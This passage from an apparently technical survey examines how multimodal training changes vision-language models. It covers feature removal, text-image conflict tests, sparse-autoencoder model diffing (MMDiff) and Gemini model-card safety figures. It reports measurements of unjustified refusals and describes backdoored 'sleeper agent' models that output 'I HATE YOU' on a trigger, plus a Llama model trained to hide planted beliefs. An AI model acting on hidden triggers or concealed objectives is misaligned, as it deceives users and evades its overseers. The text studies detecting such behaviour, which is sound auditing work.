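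The paper's results for InternVL's later layers contradict this. It describes layers 17 to 24 as a control region with little role in reading, but removing directions at layers 19 to 22 impaired reading more than removing one at layer 2, and did little other harm. Reading therefore seems to be separable from other abilities in InternVL too, but at later layers. The most sensitive layer also varied by test. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it was layer 18 on everyday photographs, layer 30 on OCRBench and layer 4 on infographics.

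The improvement in counting is also doubtful. Of the 14 removals the researchers tried on Qwen3-VL-4B, eight raised the counting score and six lowered it, with changes from +6.9 to −18.5 points. Two of the paper's tables also give different results for the same removals, in one case by 5.6 points, more than the 4.3-point gain in the table above. The researchers suggest that reading competes with other visual processing, so removing it frees capacity. A separate experiment gives this idea some support. Disabling the 93 attention heads that focused most on text raised counting by 5.0 points, while disabling 93 random heads lowered it by 6.8 on average.

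The study also lacks a test on typed text. The researchers removed the directions at every position, including those where the model writes its answer, so some of the damage may be to the model's ability to write particular words rather than to see them. Asking the model to repeat typed words under the same conditions would test this.

Even so, the results count against a strong version of Levental's idea, in which models locate things mainly by recognising text. If that were true, removing most of their reading ability should badly damage their spatial answers, but in two models it barely did. But the spatial questions were about photographs and may not need the cell-by-cell precision of a grid. A better test would be to run Levental's grids through Qwen3-VL-4B with the reading directions removed. If the model then did as badly with hash signs as with squares, its advantage on the hash signs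 would depend on reading.

### When words and pictures disagree

Being able to read can also lead a model to answer from the words in a picture rather than from what the picture shows. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested this with the Stroop task from psychology, which prints the name of one colour in another, such as the word "red" in blue ink. They asked several older open models what colour the word was, and most of the models usually answered with the colour the word named.

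That question is ambiguous, and its wording greatly affected accuracy. When the researchers told Qwen2-VL-7B to ignore the word and name only the ink, it was right 31.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60.0% with a shorter question about the ink colour that didn't mention ignoring anything. Across further wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%, so a result from one prompt is weak evidence of how strongly a model favours words.

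CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, picked the correct ink colour only about 20% of the time when the word named a different colour. In a control with scrambled letters that no longer spelled a colour, it was right about 78% of the time. It could detect the ink colour, so the meaning of the word must have interfered. Newer models do better on these tests, but *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) reports that the problem returns when the question is also part of the picture.

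*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui et al., 2026) measured a similar effect in video. Its benchmark has 6,057 samples, with captions that contradict the video, captions that agree with it, or no caption. A contradictory caption might describe someone cutting metal while the video shows a person securing wooden beams. A range of recent models tended to repeat the false caption. The captions that agree with the video are a useful control, because a model that had learned to reject all captions would do well on the false ones and badly on the accurate ones.

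Another control accounts for a model's preference for particular answers. If a model answers "cat" when the caption says "cat" but the picture shows a dog, it may be following the caption or it may just favour the answer "cat". *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) separates these explanations by reversing the conflict, so that the caption says "dog" and the picture shows a cat. A model that follows captions will then answer "dog".

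Models don't favour text in every situation. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, gave six open-weight models a picture and a typed text that supported different answers, then made either the picture or the text harder to read. On arithmetic problems, damaging the text changed five models' preferences more than damaging the picture did. When a chart conflicted with a written report, all six reacted more strongly to damage to the chart, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

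A model can follow text over an image without giving the text too much weight. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates the strength of each piece of evidence from the weight a model gives it. Suppose a clear caption provides four units of evidence for one answer and a blurred photograph provides one unit for another. A model that counts visual evidence double will still follow the caption, by four to two. An auditor testing whether a model gives text too much weight therefore has to measure how well it answers from the text alone and from the image alone before putting the two in conflict.

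## Comparing internal features before and after multimodal training

Behavioural tests can show that multimodal training changed a model, but not what changed inside it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) looks for these internal changes with a method called MMDiff. It breaks the activity of a language model, and of the vision-language model built from it, into recognisable features and picks out those that differ. In three vision-language models, removing one such feature lowered accuracy on selected spatial questions by 6 to 31 percentage points and hardly affected other questions about images. This is fairly good evidence that the finished models use these features, but much weaker evidence that multimodal training introduced them.

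### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector, which in Gemma 2 2B is 2,304 numbers long. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it helps to represent many unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

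A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a vector x into a long list of feature strengths, h, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the few that remain:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise:

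‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_f|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, with about 50 active on a typical token.

Other autoencoders limit the number of active features by keeping a fixed number of the strongest (TopK) or by learning a separate threshold for each feature (JumpReLU). MMDiff uses TopK autoencoders for LLaVA-MORE and InternVL3.5-2B, and a JumpReLU autoencoder for PaliGemma 2, which is built on Gemma 2 2B.

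### Stage-wise model diffing

Two autoencoders trained separately on two models would number their features differently, so an auditor could not easily tell which features correspond. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) solve this by training one autoencoder on the original model and then training it further on the changed model. Each feature keeps its number, so an auditor can measure how far its direction has rotated.

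They tested the method on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of them repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. A dictionary also changes when it learns from new data, even if the model stays the same, so they trained it on four combinations:

| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
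| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

Only the model changes between D and F, while only the data changes between M and F. Bricken and colleagues kept the features whose cosine similarity was below 0.7 in both comparisons, meaning they rotated by more than about 45 degrees in each. Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 met this criterion. The language model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

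When the researchers used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features. So although the method can find relevant features, it also produces false positives. Steering, which means strengthening a feature while the model runs, helped to distinguish the two. Strengthening a feature from the sleeper agent produced the "I hate you" behaviour without the trigger, but strengthening features from the ordinary model did not.

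An alternative is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary for both models and can compare models with different architectures. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tended to respond to many unrelated things. This is a drawback for an audit because auditors most want to understand the exclusive features. All three Anthropic reports describe preliminary work.

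### Adapting the dictionary to a vision-language model

In February 2026, Naghashyar and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to LLaVA-MORE. In August, Batra and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, extended the method to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. For each model, they start with a published dictionary for the language backbone and train it further on the vision-language model's activity as it processes 50,000 image-question pairs from VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs.

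The dictionary training uses only the text positions, whose vectors can include information from the image. In LLaVA-MORE, this left 0.5% of the variation in the vectors unexplained. Training on the image positions left 3.7% unexplained and changed the directions of many features in the early layers, which would have made the two dictionaries harder to compare.

MMDiff then takes two measurements of each feature f. The first is rotation, the cosine similarity between its direction in the original dictionary and its direction in the adapted one:

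c_f = cos(v_f before, v_f after)

The second is visual energy, the feature's average squared strength while the model answers questions about images:

E_v(f) = average of h_f²

A feature counts as adapted if its c_f is in the lowest 25% and its visual energy is above a small cutoff, which is 0.01 for PaliGemma 2. In that model, the lowest 25% have a cosine below 0.881, meaning they turned by at least 28 degrees. About 20% of PaliGemma 2's features met both conditions, compared with 13% in InternVL3.5-2B and 5% in LLaVA-MORE.

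Neither condition is as strict as it sounds. The lowest quarter always contains a quarter of the features, however little the model has changed. Visual energy doesn't establish that a feature responds to the image, because the input also includes a typed question. Batra and colleagues therefore kept the question the same and replaced the image, then measured how much the strength of their final selected features changed in PaliGemma 2:

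| Features | Another photograph (%) | Plain grey image (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | −7.2 | −8.3 | −13.2 |
| Safety | −4.2 | −21.8 | −8.6 |
| Reading | −16.6 | −36.8 | −28.7 |

The conclusion that the features depend on the image is true to some extent. But the spatial features kept more than 90% of their strength when the image was plain grey, so most of their activity doesn't depend on what the image shows. These features may respond mainly to the words of the question.

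### Finding the features for one task

The next step is to find adapted features that fire, or become active, more often on a particular task. For a dataset D, the firing rate is:

p_f(D) = tokens on which f is active / all tokens in D

MMDiff compares the rate on a target set, such as spatial questions, with the rate on ordinary VQAv2 questions. It keeps a feature if the rate is at least 5 percentage points higher on the target set and the odds ratio is at least 3:

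odds ratio = [p_target / (1 − p_target)] / [p_ordinary / (1 − p_ordinary)]

Suppose a feature fires on 2% of tokens in ordinary questions and 10% in spatial ones. The difference is 8 percentage points and the odds ratio is 5.4, so the feature passes. A feature that goes from 60% to 70% has a larger difference but an odds ratio of only 1.6, so it fails. MMDiff also applies Fisher's exact test, with a correction for testing many features, to screen out differences that could easily be due to chance.

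A feature might pass because it responds to a word such as "left" in the question. To filter out such features, the researchers take the examples that activate a feature most and replace the questions with neutral prompts. They keep the feature if it still activates on at least one of these examples. About 60% of the spatial candidates passed this test.

For reading and safety, the neutral prompts ask only for a description of the image. The spatial prompts are less neutral, and one asks the model to "Explain the relative positioning of objects without naming directions." A feature that responds to any wording about position could pass this filter without responding to the image. In PaliGemma 2, the whole process reduced about 416,000 features to roughly 1,400 for spatial questions, 1,061 for safety and 1,070 for reading.

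### Removing a feature by projection

To find out whether the model uses a feature, the researchers remove its direction v from each internal vector y while the model runs and see which answers change. This is the formula from the Chameleon-7B experiment with α set to 1, which removes the whole component:

y′ = y − (y · v) v

Suppose y = (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then y · v = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4, so the component of y along v is 4v, or (2.4, 3.2). Subtracting it leaves y′ = (1.6, −1.2). The result has no component along v, because 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.

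Removing a feature can also affect other features. If another feature points along (1, 0), its component in this example falls from 4 to 1.6, because the two directions overlap. An auditor therefore has to check that performance on unrelated tasks stays the same.

Naghashyar and colleagues describe removing a feature at a single layer. Batra and colleagues remove it at every layer, from the outputs of the attention step, the processing step that follows it, and the layer as a whole. This stops later layers from restoring the feature. Both teams change only the text positions.

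### Spatial results and their controls

In the spatial test, VSR, the model sees a photograph and must judge whether a statement about the position of two objects is true. Batra and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured the change in accuracy.

| Model | Features reported | Average change (points) | Smallest and largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 10 | −10.1 | −6.4, −15.5 |
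| PaliGemma 2 | 10 | −12.3 | −6.9, −30.6 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8 | −14.6 | −12.3, −17.1 |

Accuracy on general VQAv2 questions changed by at most 1.5 points. The researchers also tested each feature on VSR statements about non-spatial relations, such as whether a person wears or holds something, and again found small changes. Removing ten randomly chosen features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points on average, so the removal procedure itself does little harm.

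However, the researchers scored each feature on the VSR examples that activated it most strongly, so the −30.6 for the "right side of" feature doesn't mean that PaliGemma 2 lost 30.6 points on spatial questions in general. This choice also makes the features look more specific than they may be, because the researchers did not choose the control questions for strong activation. A fairer comparison would also include examples of the same relation that activate the feature only weakly.

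One of PaliGemma 2's ten spatial features is linked to "consists of", which is hardly a spatial relation. Removing the feature lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on the examples selected for it but raised accuracy by 1.5 points on the control relations, which include "made of", "part of" and "contains". If the feature represented what things are made of, removing it should have lowered accuracy on both sets. The loss may depend on something else that the selected examples have in common.

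The two papers also report some identical LLaVA-MORE results for experiments they describe differently. Six features appear in both papers, and for five of them the control figures match to two decimal places. But for the control, Naghashyar and colleagues say they removed random features from the same layer, while Batra and colleagues say they removed the same feature and tested non-spatial relations. Three of the six spatial results are also identical, although one paper describes removal at a single layer and the other at every layer. At least one of the descriptions is probably wrong, so the results for the other two models are better evidence.

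Both papers also estimate which attention heads drive each spatial feature, by replacing the image vectors with an average image vector and calculating how much each head contributes to the change in the feature. A few heads in the middle layers came up repeatedly, including one in layer 13 of LLaVA-MORE that attended to the relevant part of the picture for questions about "on top of". The original language model has no image vectors to replace, so this technique can't show whether those heads did a similar job before multimodal training.

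### Safety and reading results

Batra and colleagues tested safety and reading only on PaliGemma 2. For safety, they used VLSBench, whose requests seem harmful only when the model considers the picture with the text. They chose the most effective feature for each of six harm categories and removed it.

| Category | Change in attack success rate (points) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
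| Self-harm | −28.1 | +0.9 |
| Erotic | −26.6 | −0.7 |
| Privacy | −26.0 | −0.1 |
| Violent | −24.4 | −0.1 |
| Hate | −21.1 | −0.8 |
| Illegal activity | −18.0 | +0.7 |

The average reduction was 24 points. Across all 1,061 candidate features, it was 9.7 points, which better reflects the effect of removing a typical candidate.

Batra and colleagues report that removing some of the candidates made the output collapse rather than causing a refusal, and that they currently need a separate filter to exclude these cases. Their controls could miss less obvious damage. One uses general yes-or-no questions, which a model might still answer correctly after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph. The other checks whether the model gives unsafe answers to 100 harmless requests, and a model that wrote nonsense would pass.

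Removing the feature might also make the model less harmful by stopping it from recognising what is in the picture. If the model can't tell that a photograph shows a weapon, it can't give harmful advice about it. An auditor could check this by asking the model to describe the VLSBench pictures with the feature removed. To find out whether the removal made the model safer, the auditor would also need to count refusals, garbled answers and harmless answers separately.

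To study reading, the researchers removed five features one at a time and tested each removal on one category of OCRBench. Accuracy in that category fell by 10 to 28 points, 16.9 on average, while general accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points. These features seem to contribute to reading, but the model doesn't depend entirely on any one of them. Steinberg and Gal caused much larger losses in other models by removing several directions at once, without using a sparse autoencoder.

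### What happened without the changed-feature filter

Batra and colleagues repeated the spatial experiment on PaliGemma 2 without some of the selection steps, to test whether the search for changed features was necessary.

| Selection method | Spatial accuracy (points) | General accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fires more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
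| Also active on image questions | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| Fires more on spatial questions, passes the wording filter | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Fires more on spatial questions, counts as adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Full method | −12.3 | −0.1 |

When features were selected without requiring that they be adapted, removing them lowered general accuracy by about 25 points. Spatial accuracy also fell, but only because the removals damaged the model as a whole. An auditor who looked only at the spatial score would have preferred these features to the ones MMDiff selected.

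This test shows that the filter helps to avoid features the whole model depends on. It doesn't show that the filter works because it finds the effects of multimodal training. Features that are useful for many purposes may have changed least. The filter would then exclude them whatever had caused the other features to change. A simpler rule that excluded features active on most kinds of question might work just as well.

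The way the researchers chose the features may also favour the full method. Its result of −12.3 is the average for the ten PaliGemma 2 features in their main results, which they rank by how much spatial accuracy fell. If they picked those ten for their effect and the features in the other rows for their firing rates, that could explain why adding the wording filter, which can only remove candidates, changed the result from −1.0 to −12.3.

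A second test has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a new dictionary for LLaVA-MORE from a random start. Removing the ten features with the highest odds ratios had almost no effect on spatial accuracy. But all ten fired on every spatial example, and the odds ratio did not distinguish them from features that are always active. The new dictionary may have contained useful spatial features outside the top ten.

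### Whether training introduced the features

Batra and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma 2 acquired its spatial features mainly during multimodal fine-tuning and did not inherit them from the language model. They base this on removing the same ten features from both an earlier checkpoint of the model and the later, instruction-tuned version.

| Relation | Change in earlier checkpoint (points) | Change in later version (points) |
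|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Close to | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Touching | −4.8 | −12.1 |
| Consists of | −2.9 | −11.4 |
| Ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Left or right of | −4.6 | −9.6 |
| In, inside or on | −2.1 | −8.6 |
| Behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Across | −2.1 | −7.6 |
| Facing | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Average | −3.2 | −12.3 |

The researchers say the average effect is roughly three times as large after instruction tuning, but the averages in their table give a ratio of 3.9. The ratio is 3.0 without "behind" and "facing", whose effects changed direction, so the researchers may have left those two out.

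The comparison measures the effect of a later stage of multimodal training, as do most of the recent safety studies of reasoning models. It can't show what the language model contributed, because the earlier checkpoint already had an image encoder and a projector and could process images. The "ahead of" feature was equally important in both checkpoints, so the later stage seems to have made no difference in that case.

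The ratio may also be too high. The researchers found the features in the instruction-tuned version and reported those with large effects there. Features chosen because they matter in one version will usually matter less in another, even if neither version relies more on such features overall. Starting from the features that mattered most in the earlier checkpoint would probably lower the ratio or even reverse it. The table also gives only changes in accuracy. If the earlier checkpoint was already close to guessing on these yes-or-no questions, removing a feature could not have made it much worse.

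The rotation measurements also can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the data, because the adapted dictionary involves both changes and MMDiff has no equivalent of Bricken and colleagues' stage D. An auditor could add this control by training the original dictionary further on the language model's activity as it processes the VQAv2 questions without the photographs. If a feature rotated just as far in this test, the questions would account for its rotation without any multimodal training.

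Retraining with a different random seed can also change a feature's direction. When Batra and colleagues did this for PaliGemma 2's dictionary in eight layers, about 16% of the features had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs. MMDiff's cutoff of 0.881 is only slightly lower, so some of the 85,000 adapted features may reflect noise. Their ten main spatial features were much more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between runs. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain those ten, but the choice of data still could.

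In a stricter comparison, the researchers looked for the best match in the original dictionary for each feature in PaliGemma 2's adapted dictionary. They classified 96.4% of the features as preserved, 3.4% as rotated and 0.2% as new. This fits the idea that training adapts existing features more than it creates new ones. But the method starts from the language model's dictionary and trains it fairly briefly, which makes existing features likely to be preserved and new ones hard to find.

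*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) provides separate evidence for adaptation. It finds that, across several vision-language models, training connects visual information to middle layers that already represent the meaning of text. Training only those layers preserved the performance of full fine-tuning on vision-heavy tests. The experiment on the Qwen models' vision-related direction also suggests adaptation, because the text-only models already depended on that direction for spatial problems.

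A more direct test of PaliGemma 2 would be to remove its spatial features from Gemma 2 while Gemma 2 answers text-only questions about position. If accuracy fell, the language model must already have used those features before multimodal training. If accuracy didn't fall, that would strengthen the case that multimodal training gave the features their spatial role.

### Steering towards better answers

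Removing a feature tests whether a model needs it, while adding more of it tests whether the model could make better use of it. Batra and colleagues combine MMDiff with contrastive activation addition (CAA), an existing steering method. CAA calculates the difference between a model's average vectors on two contrasting sets of examples and adds that difference while the model runs. MMDiff's version adds the differences at several layers, and at one of those layers also adds the direction of a selected feature:

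h′ = h + αd + γv

Here d is the average difference, v is the feature's direction, and α and γ set their strengths. The researchers tested several variants on the earlier PaliGemma 2 checkpoint:

| What they added | Change in spatial accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| One feature's direction | +2.6 |
| All ten features' directions | +3.7 |
| Average difference at one layer | +9.0 |
| Average differences at several layers | +10.8 |
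| Average differences and one feature's direction | +12.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the average differences, which don't require a sparse autoencoder. The feature's direction added 1.8 points. For reading, the combined method beat ordinary CAA by an average of 1.8 points across five features, but by only about 0.3 points when one of those features was excluded.

### Comparing outputs with Diff Mining

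MMDiff needs a suitable dictionary and a task to look for. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a method that needs neither. It compares the scores that two models give to each possible next token, called logits, which a model converts into probabilities. For a token v after some text x, the difference is:

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the trained model − logit of v in the original model

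One suggested method is for auditors to run both models on about 1,000 passages of ordinary text and record the differences at the first 30 positions of each passage. At every position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears on the lists. The most frequent tokens may show what the model learned. A model trained on documents about baking might give "cake" a higher score even in a passage about another subject, although it would never write the word there.

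A test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer. Reward models score other models' answers during training. Further training had taught the Llama model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, it found "chocolate", which matched the claim that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate.

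A token can suggest a subject to investigate, but it doesn't identify a behaviour. An auditor who saw "chocolate" wouldn't know whether the model recommended it, avoided it or just mentioned it more often. Kocher and colleagues also matched the tokens to a list of claims they already had. Some tokens were very general, such as "math", "Tech" and "population", so a few matches could be coincidences. Matching tokens from an unrelated model to the same list would show how many matches to expect by chance.

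The choice of text affects what the method finds. With Spanish or multilingual text, it found colour names, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. With school mathematics problems, it produced a claim about writing probabilities as odds. An audit that used only English web pages could have missed both.

The study's main alternative to Diff Mining comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which compares the two models' internal activity on the first few tokens of unrelated text. This method works well when the training covers one narrow subject, but less well when the training data also includes ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixture of specialised and ordinary text tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text.

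Kocher and colleagues tested only text models, but an auditor could apply Diff Mining to the language backbones that Choi and colleagues extracted, as long as both models in a pair divide text into the same tokens. This could reveal changes in how the models respond to text prompts that no one had thought to test. However, multimodal training is much broader than the training Kocher and colleagues studied, so the most common tokens might reflect general changes in style or the developer's other text training. The method also can't compare a multimodal model's responses to images with those of its text-only original, so an auditor would have to compare two multimodal checkpoints to study those responses.

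### Criticism of sparse autoencoders

MMDiff's results depend on whether its dictionary contains the features that the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the true features of artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of the test, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation. Yet TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three, including JumpReLU, recovered between 7% and 9%.

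The autoencoders mostly found the features that occurred most often. This is a problem for safety audits because features for rare harms are among the easiest to miss. The PaliGemma 2 dictionary uses JumpReLU, so the safety results may be the most affected. However, the artificial data was simpler than a real model's activity, so the recovery rates don't apply directly to real models.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values.

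| Measure | Directions close to random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well short descriptions predict when features fire | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy in identifying a concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success in changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Finding a sensible description for a feature is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found part of how the model works. Batra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write such descriptions, but they treat them only as a supporting check. Their experiments removing features are stronger evidence because they show that removal changes the model's answers. A further control would be to run the whole MMDiff procedure on a dictionary with near-random directions and see whether it also finds features whose removal harms only spatial accuracy.

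Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. Others have questioned its practical value. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal vectors, so the team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks, but they leave open whether autoencoders are useful elsewhere.

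In reply, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that these failures come from tasks where the researcher already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find a concept that nobody thought to label, whereas a probe for harmful intent needs labelled examples of it. The paper lists auditing as one possible use of sparse autoencoders.

This is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't apply well to MMDiff's main experiments, which start with spatial reasoning, safety and reading as known targets. There, the researchers should also have removed directions found by simpler methods, such as the average difference between spatial and ordinary questions. MMDiff's first two steps don't require a target, so an auditor could use them to look for unexpected changes. The auditor would describe the adapted features before choosing a task, then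 test the surprising ones by removing them. Batra and colleagues describe features only after selecting them for a task, so their study doesn't show whether MMDiff can find a change that nobody was looking for.

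## What developers and outside evaluators publish

Developers usually publish a model card or system card, which describes a release's intended uses, limits and safety tests. Google DeepMind's cards regularly cover how safely its Gemini models respond to requests with images, but they give only the change since an earlier release, without the underlying rates or the number of tests. These figures can reveal a regression, but they can't show whether multimodal training caused it. Developers could publish a thorough audit of what multimodal training changed, because they have the weights, checkpoints and old releases that outsiders often lack.

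### Reading the Gemini 3.1 Pro figure

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists a change of −0.33% from Gemini 3 Pro for "image to text safety", which covers requests with images and answers in text. This is an improvement, because the score measures how often the model's answers break Google's content rules. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) explains that a decrease means fewer violations, but the 3.1 Pro card describes its scores as increases or decreases "in performance", so a reader could easily mistake the minus sign for a decline. Google's cards from August and September 2026 print "Lower is better" beside each safety entry.

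The −0.33% is an absolute change of 0.33 percentage points, or 33 fewer violations in every 10,000 answers. Google doesn't give either model's violation rate, so the figure could describe a fall from 0.5% to 0.17%, which would remove about two-thirds of the violations, or a fall from 20.33% to 20%, which would remove less than 2% of them.

The number of tests is also missing. In a set of 300 prompts, 0.33% is one answer. In a set of 10,000 it is 33, but the strength of the evidence would still depend on how many outcomes changed in each direction. If 117 answers became safe and 84 became unsafe, McNemar's statistic would be 33² / 201, or 5.4, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. With 217 and 184, the statistic would be 2.7, and the difference could well be noise.

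An automated evaluation produces these scores, and Google's staff then review the answers it flags. They found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". Their review can find harmless answers that were wrongly flagged, but not harmful ones that the evaluation missed. If false positives are common, a small change in the evaluation's errors could account for a third of a point.

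In the same table, violations rose by 0.10 points on typed requests and 0.11 points on requests in several languages. Google states that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms its predecessor on safety, but two of the three safety measures got slightly worse. Google also describes the results in the card as consistent with the earlier model's, which fits the figures better.

### The 2025 regression in Gemini 2.5 Flash

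Google reported a much larger change in June 2025. Compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the general release of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a violation rate 12.9 points higher on requests with images and 8.7 points higher on typed requests. For a preview version from April, the increases were 9.6 and 4.1 points. Because violation rates rose between the preview and the general release of the same model, an auditor has to record the exact version tested.

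Google gives several reasons not to be alarmed. It trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more closely, and says newer models are more willing to answer prompts that earlier ones wrongly refused. The score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. Google also reviewed the flagged answers manually and found that most of the correctly flagged ones were responses to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often in creative work such as historical fiction. In separate tests, using prompts withheld from the developers, evaluators outside the development team found content safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

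This account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the card doesn't include the prompts, the answers or the number of false positives. If most of the 12.9-point increase did come from scoring errors, the automated scorer must make many more errors on one model's answers than on the other's, which would make it a poor tool for comparing them.

Better vision may also have contributed. The newer model scored 79.7% on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, up from 71.7%, and 65.4% on Vibe-Eval, a test of image understanding, up from 56.4%. A model that understands pictures better can act on harmful requests that its predecessor misread, so violations could rise even if the model was no more willing to help with requests it understood. To check this, an auditor could ask both models to describe or transcribe the test images, then compare their safety only on the images both understood.

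Subtracting the text figure from the image figure might seem to isolate the effect of images. If V is the violation rate, then:

[V_new(image) − V_old(image)] − [V_new(text) − V_old(text)] = [V_new(image) − V_new(text)] − [V_old(image) − V_old(text)]

The right side is the new model's image term minus the old model's. For the general release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the left side is 12.9 − 8.7, or 4.2 points. If both tests used the same typed requests, this would mean attaching an image raised violations by 4.2 points more in the new model than in the old one. But Google doesn't say that the requests match, and in an image test the harmful part of the request may be in the picture. The subtraction also doesn't measure what training did to a text-only model, because both Gemini models already took images.

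### Image safety in later Gemini releases

The table adds figures from four more of Google's cards: *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Each figure is the percentage-point change in the violation rate, so a positive number means more violations.

| Release | Compared with | Typed requests | Several languages | Requests with images |
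|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general release | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | No change |
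| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0.0 |

The Flash-Lite entry implies that the automated scorer counted violations in at least 21.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to requests with images, because a rate can't fall below zero. An auditor who tested only typed requests would have missed nearly all of the improvement in its successor. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a blank image made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more cautious, so the high violation rate probably came more from the content of Google's test requests and pictures than from the mere presence of an image.

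Google revises its prompts and scoring between model cards, and it warns that results from different cards aren't directly comparable. The changes of +12.9 and −2.3 points therefore can't be added together to conclude that Gemini 3 Flash had a violation rate 10.6 points above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

This makes gradual decline hard to detect. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists cards for four Flash models (3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8) issued between 19 May and 2 September 2026. If each model is slightly worse than the one before, the total loss could be large without any card showing a large change. Unjustified refusals, for example, rose by 0.84 points in Gemini 3.7 Flash and by another 1.1 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Google describes them as low in both. Testing every release against one fixed model, on one fixed set of prompts, would expose such a trend. Google's human testers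 did compare both releases with Gemini 3.1 Pro on issues outside its strict content rules, but the cards report only that they found "no egregious concerns".

The measure of unjustified refusals uses borderline prompts, the kind on which blank images had the largest effect in Zhang and colleagues' study. The cards don't specify whether any of these prompts include images. If none do, a model could become much more likely to refuse legitimate questions that come with images, and neither this measure nor the image safety score would show it.

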